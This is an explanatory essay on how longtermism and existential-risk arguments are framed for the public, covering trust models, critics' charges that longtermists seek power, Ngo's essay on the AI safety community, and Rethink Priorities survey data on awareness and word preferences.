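# Messaging on existential risk and longtermism: framing, public trust and the suspicion of seeking power

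## What is longtermism, and what would it mean to trust the people who argue for it?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017. Many of the view's supporters belong to effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad point out in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that people who call for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually mean decades, perhaps a century. Longtermists consider how present actions might affect the world thousands or even millions of years from now.

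Supporters of longtermism want governments, donors and voters to act on it, so they have to address people who have never heard of it. They can present care for the long-term future as something in which everyone has a stake and a say (a shared-project frame), or as a task for a group with special knowledge who act on others' behalf (an expert-project frame). The choice may affect whether listeners trust them.

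### The argument and its stronger version

MacAskill made the case to a general audience in the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). It starts from three premises, which Plant (2023) sets out in a review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Future people matter morally.
2. There may be a great many of them.
3. People alive today can make their lives go better.

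MacAskill concludes that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Plant objects that this does not follow from MacAskill's premises, because the same argument with "philosophers" in place of "future people" would make the welfare of philosophers a key moral priority too. The argument needs a further premise about how the claims of future people compare with everyone else's.

MacAskill had offered a modest version of longtermism in an earlier post, *‘Longtermism’*, which held that society currently favours the living over those who will come later, and that we should correct this. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, reconstructs a far more demanding version. If we can expect to affect billions or quadrillions of lives, we ought to do so, and this duty outweighs almost anything else, including promises, loyalty to friends and even the duty not to harm. Riedener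 rejects this argument's assumption that people in a million years should matter to us as much as our contemporaries do. Plant has a related doubt. Most far-future people are hypothetical, because whether they ever exist depends on what we do, and it is unclear whether we can benefit or harm hypothetical people.

The demanding version leads to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, because so many people may live then. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it first as a claim about value and then as a matching claim about what we ought to do. The value claim is that, in the most important decisions, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to start at some surprisingly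 distant point, say 100 years from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a person should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets as their benchmark for doing good now. About $4,000 spent on bednets saves a life, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The smallest future in their table, in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, contains 10¹⁴ lives. If preventing extinction would secure that future, $100 would match the bednets by cutting the probability of extinction by 0.025 ÷ 10¹⁴, or 2.5 chances in ten million billion. Their largest scenario, with digital minds across the Milky Way, has 10⁴⁵ lives, so the required cut is proportionally smaller. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the argument may depend on a controversial way of treating very small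 probabilities.

In everyday use, longtermism and strong longtermism differ by one word. In 2021 MacAskill settled on calling the long-term future *a* key moral priority for longtermism and *the* key moral priority for strong longtermism. This was partly because MacAskill guessed that most people would find the weaker claim attractive and expected "a lot of pushback" against the stronger one. Environmentalists say that the environment is important, not that it always comes first, and the only movements MacAskill could think of that said their cause always comes first were totalitarian Marxism and fascism. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also denies, in its introduction to longtermism, that only future generations matter.

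Writers still use the term differently, though. Riedener uses "longtermism" on its own to mean the strong view, so a critic and an advocate can argue about longtermism while discussing different claims. In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, the psychologists Law, Syropoulos and colleagues say that strong versions have intensified the public backlash because they appear to set future people against people in need today. This is their interpretation, given as background to studies of poverty and inequality, and they did not measure it.

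### Preventing catastrophe for the sake of the living

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Reducing such risks is the cause most closely tied to longtermism, but a person can support either without the other. MacAskill notes that someone who thinks extinction is likely this century could work to prevent it purely for the sake of people alive today, while a longtermist might prefer to improve values or political institutions.

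In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley quantify the case for prevention based on the interests of people alive today. They count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than most definitions of a global catastrophe use. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put an American's chance of dying in such an event within a decade at about 1%. They list preventive measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. For a population of 330 million, this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount at 7% a year. The benefit comes to $646 billion,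 about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is a low bar, but they do not derive the figure. Under these cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans alone do not justify the costs if the measures achieve less than about three-quarters of that reduction. Under the assumptions they consider more realistic, the total benefits are over twenty times the costs, which leaves much more room for error.

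They also have a political reason for leaving strong longtermism out of government. A state that followed it would raise taxes and cut things like Social Security and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and would lose most of its citizens' support. So advocates can argue for pandemic prevention without mentioning the far future.

### Changing the emphasis and changing the content

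A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some features prominent and so suggests how to judge it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22% when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

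Those two descriptions are logically equivalent, which competing political frames usually are not. Entman also cites survey research on AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two questions brought different considerations to mind.

In a 2007 review of framing theory, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum of a person's ratings of a proposal on different considerations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone rates a disease-monitoring scheme +3 for saving lives and −2 for privacy. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 2.1 − 0.6 = +1.5, and the person is in favour. With the weights reversed, it is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and the person is opposed. A speaker can change the emphasis, dwelling on lives saved to try to shift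 the weights, or change the content, explaining that nobody can trace a sample to a household to try to improve the −2 rating.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because listeners draw conclusions from emphasis. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review the psychology of framing and regard framing effects as a sensible reaction to messages that carry different information. Someone who hears "we will all decide this together" reasonably infers that they will have a say.

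### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Trust here means a willingness to rely on someone. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control them. It depends partly on how trusting a person is in general and partly on how trustworthy the other party seems. The paper divides trustworthiness into ability (competence in the relevant area), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable).

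A speaker can do well on one part of the model and badly on another. For example, Plant's review does not dispute MacAskill's ability, and refers to the "painstaking rigour he is clearly capable of". Plant's complaint is about what the model calls integrity. Plant finds the book "uncomfortably polemical" and objects that MacAskill presents disputed premises as uncontroversial to readers who are likely to take a philosopher's word for it.

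Benevolence poses a particular problem for longtermists. Mayer and colleagues define it as goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, which is different from concern for humanity at large or for people in a million years. A listener could think a strong longtermist principled, well informed and deeply kind, and still expect their own interests to rank below those of future people.

### Two messages about one policy

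Shulman and Thornley mention a proposal to monitor US waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens, at a running cost of about $10 billion a year. Here is an invented appeal for it in the shared-project frame:

> Another pandemic could kill millions of people alive today and do lasting harm to those who come after. Testing wastewater across the country for unfamiliar germs would give early warning and cost about $10 billion a year to run. We all have a stake in this, because any of us could fall ill. A panel of residents, drawn by lot, will decide where to test and who may see the results. You can come to a meeting near you and tell the panel what you want.

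And in the expert-project frame:

> Another pandemic could kill millions of people alive today and do lasting harm to future generations. Testing wastewater across the country for unfamiliar germs would give early warning. It would cost about $10 billion a year to run. We are specialists who have studied outbreaks for years. A board of scientists will decide where to test and who may see the results. Write to your representative and ask for the money.

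The first three sentences are identical. The rest differs in four ways, and the last column gives guesses about their effects, not findings.

| | Shared project | Expert project | What it might do to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who "we" are | Everyone in the country | The specialists | Benevolence: the listener is inside the group or outside it |
| Why "we" should be heard | Anyone could fall ill | Years of study | Ability: only the specialists offer evidence of competence |
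| Who decides | Residents drawn by lot | A board of scientists | Integrity, for listeners who care about fair procedure; ability, for those who doubt that a lay panel can do the job |
| What the listener should do | Come and give a view | Lobby for funding | Benevolence: the speaker wants the listener's opinion or only the listener's help |

Changing who decides changes the content of the message, because a panel with real authority is a different institution from a board of scientists. Promising such a panel also means little unless something holds the speaker to the promise. If the shared-project message did better in an experiment, nobody could tell whether the word "we" or the panel was responsible. Finding out could involve varying the four differences independently, which takes sixteen versions. A simpler test of emphasis alone would have the panel and the board decide jointly in both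 messages, with one message focusing on the residents and the other on the scientists.

The panel might also increase support for the scheme without increasing trust in the scientists. People need trust most where they cannot check or control what others do, and a resident may back the scheme more strongly because they expect the panel to control the scientists.

### Five different outcomes

Researchers can ask whether a listener liked a message, agreed with its claims, supports the policy, trusts the speaker, or thinks the speaker is after something. The same person can respond favorably on some of these and unfavorably on others, so a survey that measures only liking can miss disagreement and suspicion. Plant found MacAskill's book "joyful, even moving, to read" but its argument unpersuasive, while accepting that we already have reason to care about its practical priorities, such as pandemics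 and wars. Plant also suspects that part of longtermism's allure is the wish to believe that we can alter history, calling it "dangerously like altruism for megalomaniacs".

The last outcome, perceived intent, is what listeners believe a speaker is trying to achieve, whatever the speaker says. It is close to benevolence but broader. A listener may think that the wastewater specialists want to prevent a pandemic, get a bigger budget, or gain power over other people's lives, as some critics say longtermists do. The listener may also believe several of these at once. Believing that someone means well does not guarantee trust, since a listener may still think that person incompetent.

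Listeners can hear the same message and judge the speaker's aims differently. Entman points out that the frame in a listener's mind may not match the one the speaker intended. One person could find the line "We are specialists who have studied outbreaks for years" reassuring, while another could hear it as a claim to be in charge, and both might still vote for the testing.

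## Why do some people see longtermism as a bid for power?

In a short online post in June 2023, a longtermist warned fellow effective altruists that people see longtermists as power-seeking and that this view is reasonable. The writer's explanation focused on the word "we".

1. Longtermists say that almost everyone is overlooking something enormous, the long-term future, and that we should try to influence it.
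2. By "we" they mean everyone.
3. Listeners take "we" to mean the longtermists.
4. So listeners hear that a small group with a clever argument is going to take charge of something nobody thought a person could or should control.
5. This sounds worse if the group does not seem to deserve more influence, and many longtermists (the writer included) are fairly wealthy, well-educated white men.

The writer still considered this a misreading, because longtermists do not see gaining power as a core goal, but conceded in a footnote that they often pursue it indirectly, for example by trying to get policymakers to listen. In another footnote, the writer excluded dictators and "other ne'er-do-wells" from "everyone". A reader replied that many power-seekers in history have seen their rivals as ne'er-do-wells, so a "we" with that exception might include very few people. The writer also came to agree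 that longtermists want to act on behalf of everyone, which is not the same as everyone acting.

The post cited two critics, the philosophers Émile Torres and Alice Crary, as evidence that listeners hear "we" this way. Torres does distrust longtermists' "we", but for almost the opposite reason. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres repeatedly puts "our potential" in quotation marks. By Torres's account, this potential involves replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species, colonising the universe and filling it with simulated people, and longtermists think all of us have a duty to bring it about. Torres objects that this "we" includes listeners too readily, by committing them to a future they never chose. A speaker who answered Torres by stressing that we are all in this together would confirm the complaint.

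Another reader of the post doubted that the speakers' identity was the main problem. Most people have never studied arguments like these, the reader argued, and they think of a smooth car salesman when someone presents huge numbers and unfamiliar ideas, then asks for a share of national income to prevent very unlikely disasters. That would be a problem for both the shared-project and expert-project frames.

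### The case made by Torres and Crary

Torres, a former longtermist, once published a book defending the general idea. Four years later, in *Against longtermism*, Torres called the worldview "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

Torres's Current Affairs essay explains why, starting from a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill. If 10¹⁴ people will live provided humanity avoids extinction, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives in expectation (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). Torres imagines two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that cuts the risk by this tiny amount, and says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to choose between them. Torres then asks whether any means would be off-limits when the stakes are this high. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed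 limits on what people may do for the sake of the far future, but adds that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined "existential risk", has argued for keeping preemptive violence and global surveillance as options.

The arithmetic only partly supports Torres's conclusion. It ranks outcomes, and a person can accept the ranking while believing that nobody may kill, lie or seize office to bring about the better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument to spending money and choosing a career. However, in the demanding version of longtermism that Riedener reconstructs, the duty to future people outweighs even the duty not to harm, so it is fair to ask individual longtermists which harms, if any, they think benefits to future people can justify.

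Torres also objects to how longtermists treat critics. After Torres self-published a short critique, three colleagues dropped joint projects with Torres under pressure from longtermists. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, criticised an idea in one of the movement's Facebook groups. Within an hour the comment had disappeared, and someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned Jenkins to say that people could not post such things. These accounts come from one side of a bitter dispute, and Torres received most of the other accounts privately.

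The essay's most awkward passage for anyone thinking about messages quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who finds some people in this field "super-strategic and willing to say whatever will achieve their goals". As an example, Torres cites an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who urged the movement to take climate change more seriously, arguing that it might otherwise lose credibility and alienate potential members. Torres saw this as marketing. Someone who thinks longtermists are this strategic has no reason to believe a friendlier message, because a strategic speaker would send it whether or not they meant it.

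In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's largest funders, went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Bankman-Fried had set out to get rich so that he could give the money away. Torres wrote in Salon (2022) that longtermism could "justify" far worse things than fraud, but distinguished the "moderate" longtermism of MacAskill's book from a "radical" kind.

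Torres has since criticised a wider set of ideas. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies influential in Silicon Valley, including effective altruism and longtermism. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) argues that many technology leaders look forward to digital beings replacing biological humans. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticises Torres for writing as if anyone who holds one of these views holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI but are not transhumanists, who hope that technology will let us transcend the human condition.

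*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) focuses more on money. Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but does not think this excuses the movement. In Crary's view, longtermist organisations, like other rich foundations, can decide what counts as good and shape public life while answering to almost nobody, and tax exemptions add to the problem by taking away money that voters could otherwise have decided how to spend. Crary also describes close ties between the movement's leaders and FTX. MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried since 2012 and sat on the advisory team of FTX's charitable fund, which committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yet Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow" and argues that the movement would be just as corrupt if it followed every law.

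Crary's argument does not fit well with the last step of the 2023 post. Crary finds it troubling that a group of white men at an elite university came up with longtermism, but says the objections are not fundamentally about that. More diverse spokespeople with the same donors and the same lack of accountability would not address Crary's main complaint.

Crary also points out that MacAskill defends the weaker version of longtermism in a book for the public and the stronger one in academic work. He has been open about preferring a claim that more people would accept. Sympathetic readers may think he makes the modest claim because it is easier to defend, but suspicious ones may suspect that he has one doctrine for the public and another in private.

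Crary (2026) argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that longtermism serves AI companies. In Crary's account, it presents building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all or most domains) as humanity's most important philanthropic project, which lets companies play down the harm they do now. Rich donors fund the institutes that make these ideas respectable. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found two of them. One of these, the Future of Life Institute, received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

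Eliezer Yudkowsky's views are hard to reconcile with this argument. Crary places Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in the same tradition, but Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and to bomb rogue data centres if necessary. An industry would be unlikely to use such a proposal as cover. The proposal could still alarm someone who worries about power, since halting a technology worldwide takes a great deal of power.

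### Motives, methods and ideas

People who call longtermism a bid for power may mean any of these:

- **Longtermists want power.** This is about motive, and the best evidence would be what they say in private, or what they do when they could advance their cause by giving up influence.
- **Their methods gather power.** This is about behaviour and its effects. Outsiders can check budgets, appointments and lobbying without knowing what anyone intends.
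- **Their ideas would justify taking power.** This is about what follows from the philosophy, and it could be true even if no longtermist had ever acted on it.

Crary makes the claims about methods and ideas but grants that many longtermists are sincere. Torres is mostly concerned with the ideas, although the quotation from Knutsson also casts doubt on motives. The 2023 post defends longtermists' motives, so even if it fully succeeded, it would not answer much of what these two critics say.

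Defenders of longtermism have a stronger answer to Torres's criticism of its ideas. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* explains that Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential and leaves it to a "Long Reflection" to decide what to do with that potential. Supporters of this plan want no transhumanist enhancement or large-scale space settlement until the reflection is over. If humanity then chose to stay human and on Earth, longtermists would not have to count this as a loss.

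This answers the charge that longtermism commits everyone to Bostrom's future. But some people would want to start enhancing themselves or settling space early, and somebody would have to stop them. A person worried about power would first ask who would stop them, and on whose authority.

### Ngo's argument about methods

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community, which works to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, is "structurally power-seeking". The community overlaps with longtermism, but many of its members are worried about people alive today. Ngo meant that the community tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its reasons. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, favors people who share its worries when hiring and making grants, keeps some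 research secret and recruits students. Ngo did not call any of this selfish, or even mistaken, and said that some of it is necessary to get anything done.

Ngo thought that the AI safety community does more of it than most other advocacy groups, for these reasons:

- Its members care unusually much about results, and for someone reasoning backwards from a desired result, getting power is an obvious step.
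- They feel great urgency and responsibility, and many expect the rest of the world to act too late.
- They concentrate on elites with similar motivations, partly because the movement is young and the risks are abstract.

Ngo later added the movement's rapid growth.

According to Ngo, society has strong defences against anyone who gathers power. Examples include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, complaints about companies that keep their models closed, the question of whose values AI will follow, and a movement to speed up AI and keep it open-source. These defences apply even to people with good intentions. People often invent arguments to justify a grab for power, so it makes sense for outsiders to ignore the argument and look at who would gain. If this is right, telling listeners about one's motives does almost nothing to reassure them.

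Ngo's essay first proposed two remedies, legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy means informing the public and building mechanisms that stop anyone from gaining too much power, even from very advanced AI. Competence means caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they can respond sensibly in a crisis. In the discussion that followed, Ngo stressed that both are ways of getting by with less power and that both have drawbacks. A movement that puts legitimacy first will find it harder to carry out its own ideas when others disagree, and one that puts competence first will try less hard to get its own people into office. In an edit to the essay, Ngo added a third remedy, which may matter most in practice. It is for people to stop thinking that it is their job to ensure that things go well. That mindset leads them to try to control others, and when this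 backfires they worry more and seek still more control.

Several readers thought that Ngo had described ordinary advocacy. One asked whether someone who goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy is seeking power too. Ngo replied that it is a matter of degree, and that a single event does not count but pitching yourself to powerful people at every opportunity does. A commenter on the 2023 post had made a similar point about Students for Sensible Drug Policy, which starts student groups, asks for donations and lobbies for new laws. Another replied that longtermists stand out because they have and seek so much power for such a small movement, and because wider society does not agree on their aims. This standard is better than Ngo's because it explains why hardly anyone worries about the drug-policy students.

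Another reader doubted that power alone causes a backlash, because Harvard and Goldman Sachs recruit more elite students than all effective altruist groups combined, yet few people accuse them of plotting to run the world. This reader blamed other things, such as broken norms, FTX's crimes, and the movement's inability to show credibly that it would not disempower others. Ngo partly agreed, and suggested that a broad political agenda, private dealings with powerful people and an open-ended scope also make outsiders suspicious.

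No one in the discussion had measured any of this. When someone asked whether the AI safety community seeks more power than the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one, Ngo said the claim covered most advocacy groups, not all, and admitted to being unsure. One sceptic thought that environmentalism scored at least as high on every feature in Ngo's list, and that a proper comparison would need "an army of sociologists". Readers also disagreed about whether the movement to speed up AI was a reaction to the safety community's behaviour at all. Some expected the movement's supporters to fight any regulation, however modestly those calling for it behaved.

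Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and the essay did not mention this until readers complained. They pointed out that OpenAI was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and might benefit if the safety community had less influence. Ngo replied that people already assume companies seek power. The complaint does not show that any of Ngo's arguments are wrong, but it illustrates one of them, because these readers believed Ngo was sincere and still wanted to know whose power the advice would increase.

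### Is the suspicion a misreading?

Some people who replied to the 2023 post did not think that it was. They mentioned Bankman-Fried's attempt to get candidates elected to the US Congress, and two rather lavish venues, Wytham Abbey and the Rose Garden Inn, which had received significant funding from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that supports longtermist work. The election spending is direct evidence about longtermists' methods, though it came from one donor. The venues are weak evidence that longtermists seek power. The people running them would say that beautiful surroundings help guests do more good, and a listener who doesn't believe this might conclude that longtermists are self-indulgent without thinking that they want to rule anyone.

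The plans for a "pivotal act" are more serious. People associated with MIRI have discussed using an AI just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, although Yudkowsky says this particular plan would not work. One commenter on the 2023 post thought it sounded like temporarily seizing control of the future without much concern for consent. Yudkowsky originally hoped that AI would eventually carry out what humanity collectively wants, which reminded the commenter of Lenin's expectation that the state would wither away once the dictatorship of the proletariat had served its purpose.

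In the debate over Ngo's essay, people who knew MIRI's history disagreed about what it had intended. Some remembered that in its early years it planned to launch such a system itself. Others said that it had only discussed what someone with a very powerful AI ought to do, and that asking a government to act gives the asker hardly any extra power. Someone else objected that a private group would have to begin with something like terrorism and might end up in an insurrection. Even on the most generous account, people at MIRI were openly considering whether a few actors should overrule everybody else for the good of all, which is what Torres fears the ideas would justify. But this plan concerns AI and comes from one part of the field, and a person can reject it completely while believing that the long-term future is a key moral priority.

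Much of longtermists' influence is more ordinary than this. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* presents Ord's advisory roles as credentials, including those with the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK Prime Minister's Office. Devex, a news outlet for the aid industry, mentions his advice to the United Nations alongside longtermism's "deep-pocketed tech billionaire boosters", which makes the advice look like evidence of influence. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, a record of advising governments should raise a speaker's perceived ability. It may also lower the speaker's perceived benevolence among people who wonder why a small movement has such good access.

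The suspicion is largely correct about methods. Longtermists seek money, recruits and the attention of powerful people, as most advocates do. The suspicion is harder to defend as a claim about what most longtermists want, and even Crary does not make that claim.

### How common is the suspicion?

One person who replied to the 2023 post had selected British teenagers for a fellowship. Applicants had to watch a video and give their strongest objection to its argument. The selector read all 334 answers, 153 about an animated film on improving the future a million years from now and 181 about a TED talk by MacAskill on the most important moral problems of our time, and could not remember the worry about power coming up "very much if at all". Many applicants objected that it was wrong to put the future ahead of people who are suffering today.

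This is useful evidence against the idea that anyone who hears the argument immediately suspects a power grab. It cannot tell us much more than that:

- The instructions asked applicants to focus on the core argument, which steers them away from complaints about the speaker.
- Each applicant gave a strongest objection, so a milder suspicion would not appear.
- They were applying for a place, and had a reason not to accuse the people behind the ideas of bad motives.
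- They were clever British teenagers, not policymakers or journalists, and may not have known who funds the movement.
- The selector was relying on memory. If a count had found no mention at all in 334 answers, the usual statistical rule (3 ÷ 334) would put the true rate among similar applicants below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Without a count, no such figure is available.

The selector offered to share the anonymised answers with anyone willing to sort them. The post's writer agreed that the question might have excluded the worry, but still took the result as some evidence against it.

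A more basic problem with calling the suspicion common is that hardly anyone has heard of longtermism, according to surveys of the general public. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close links to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. The survey included made-up names and terms to see how many people would claim to recognise them.

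| Name or term | Share of US adults who said they had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Longtermism | 5% |
| "Globally Neutral Advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| OpenAI | 62% |

Fewer people said they had heard of longtermism than of a made-up term. For MacAskill and Bostrom, the share was 1–2%, about the same as for a made-up person. When Rethink Priorities asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words, the share who seemed to know what it was fell from 12% to between 1% and 2%. Polls without such checks can mislead, as *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* argues about a figure from the polling company YouGov.

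The collapse of FTX does not seem to have made effective altruism famous. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports on a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, seven months before the bankruptcy. *Pulse 2024* compared later results with earlier surveys and found no reliable increase in awareness since the crash. At least ten times as many Americans recognise Bankman-Fried's name as can explain effective altruism, which he promoted.

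Among the few people who knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Under the strictest test of awareness, those who had also heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 for those who hadn't. The FTX scandal may explain the gap, or people who follow financial news may differ in other ways. The sample is also small, since 1–2% of 5,600 is only about 56 to 112 people.

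Rethink Priorities then gave everyone else a short description of effective altruism, which mentioned risks to the long-term future as one of its causes. Of this group, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% were negative. The description didn't mention billionaires, lobbying or FTX, so the responses show how people react to the idea before they hear criticism of the movement. They also measure how people felt about effective altruism, rather than what they think effective altruists want.

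Trust has suffered more visibly inside the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* found that effective altruists' trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than in December 2022, just after FTX collapsed. Among respondents, 46% wanted the community to make further changes in response to the collapse, and 26% disagreed. These people already accept much of the argument, and they know far more than the public about who runs and funds the organisations.

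Researchers could test the 2023 post directly and cheaply by showing MacAskill's talk to a cross-section of the public, then asking whom "we" refers to and what the speaker hopes to gain. If a random half of the viewers first read a paragraph about the movement's donors, the researchers could also see whether the suspicion comes from the argument or from what people learn about those making it.

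## Which words for these ideas do people like, and do warnings of extinction put them off?

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) urged effective altruists to talk less about longtermism to people who aren't philosophers. Many of the projects they fund aim to prevent pandemics, nuclear wars and AI disasters in the next few decades. Alexander argued that the risk of a disaster killing "you and everyone you know" is a more compelling reason to support this work than longtermism. An advocate who starts with people in the year 30,000 asks listeners to accept a disputed moral claim before telling them that they are in danger themselves.

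Alexander thought that caring about the far future rarely changes what people should do now. Counting future generations makes a tiny reduction in extinction risk worth far more, but Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably estimate such small probabilities, and thought $30 million would probably buy a much bigger reduction than one in a million. Some readers disagreed, arguing that longtermists have much more reason to build bunkers, because a disease that kills everyone is only slightly worse for people alive today than one that kills 99% of them, but vastly worse for the long-term future.

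MacAskill replied that advocates should promote their goals, because people who adopt only the means may act in ways that don't serve those goals. Someone who gives up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help animals. Similarly, someone who learns about AI from a warning about their own death might decide that the technology could benefit them enormously, judge the risk small by comparison, and want AI sooner.

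MacAskill also cited private message tests by Rethink Priorities, in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. Of the three messages that did best, one used the Covid pandemic to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future, one warned that your children or grandchildren could well face such a threat, and one spoke of a good future for our children's grandchildren. A reader pointed out that two of these are mainly warnings about risk, which if anything supports Alexander. When the researchers tested terms, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both did better than "existential risk".

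The dispute was partly about what advocates should talk about, not just which of the two terms they should use. "Existential risk" also refers to the long-term future, because it can mean a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Alexander was recommending that advocates talk about the deaths of people now alive, which they can do without either term.

MacAskill suggested promoting a variety of "memes" that longtermists believe, and seeing which caught on. One reader disliked the word because it sounded as if longtermists wanted to trick people into a belief instead of giving them arguments. Knutsson made a similar complaint about "super-strategic" longtermists, but this reader was otherwise friendly and was glad people were thinking carefully about communication.

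### Three pilot studies

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, of how the public reacts to these words. In all three, people rated items on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", with 4 as the midpoint.

About 1,400 US adults read either a moderate or a more controversial description, chosen at random, of each of eight causes. They then rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to that cause. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked a movement less after reading the controversial description, but the difference varied a lot. It was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, where neither description mentioned extinction.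 There was no apparent difference for pandemic preparedness, although the controversial description warned of man-made diseases that could destroy humanity.

Rethink Priorities suggested that Covid had made such warnings seem less alarmist. The paired descriptions also differed in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction". Still, the pandemic result is evidence that mentioning the destruction of humanity doesn't always make people like a cause less.

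Another study split about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One saw only the names of various ideas, one saw only their descriptions, and one saw both. The description of longtermism was close to MacAskill's weaker version, but added that the future might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. When people had to pick the ideas they liked most and least, more people chose longtermism as their least liked than any other idea, and fewer chose it as their favourite.

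People mostly rated names lower than descriptions, because more of them gave a neutral answer when they saw only a name. Adding a description improved the ratings of most items but did little for longtermism, which suggests that the word's unfamiliarity wasn't the only problem. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was one of the better-liked names, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving", while "existential security" scored relatively poorly.

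The last study asked about 1,200 UK adults to rate seven ideas and causes, each with a name and a description. In the comments, David Moss of Rethink Priorities gave these figures for four of them:

| Item | Mean rating out of 7 | Chance that a person likes AI safety more |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
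| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The last column gives the probability of superiority. For longtermism, it means there is about a 78% chance that a person picked at random rated AI safety higher. A figure of 50% would mean that neither item had an advantage. The measure ignores how much higher the rating is. If 78 people out of 100 gave AI safety a 6 and longtermism a 5, and the other 22 did the reverse, the figure would be 78% even though everyone liked both. In the real data, longtermism came last by a wide margin, but its average rating was still above the midpoint.

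Rethink Priorities also asked the UK respondents which topic they would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, closely followed by AI safety, and longtermism was last again. Pandemic preparedness did relatively poorly on this question although people liked it, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

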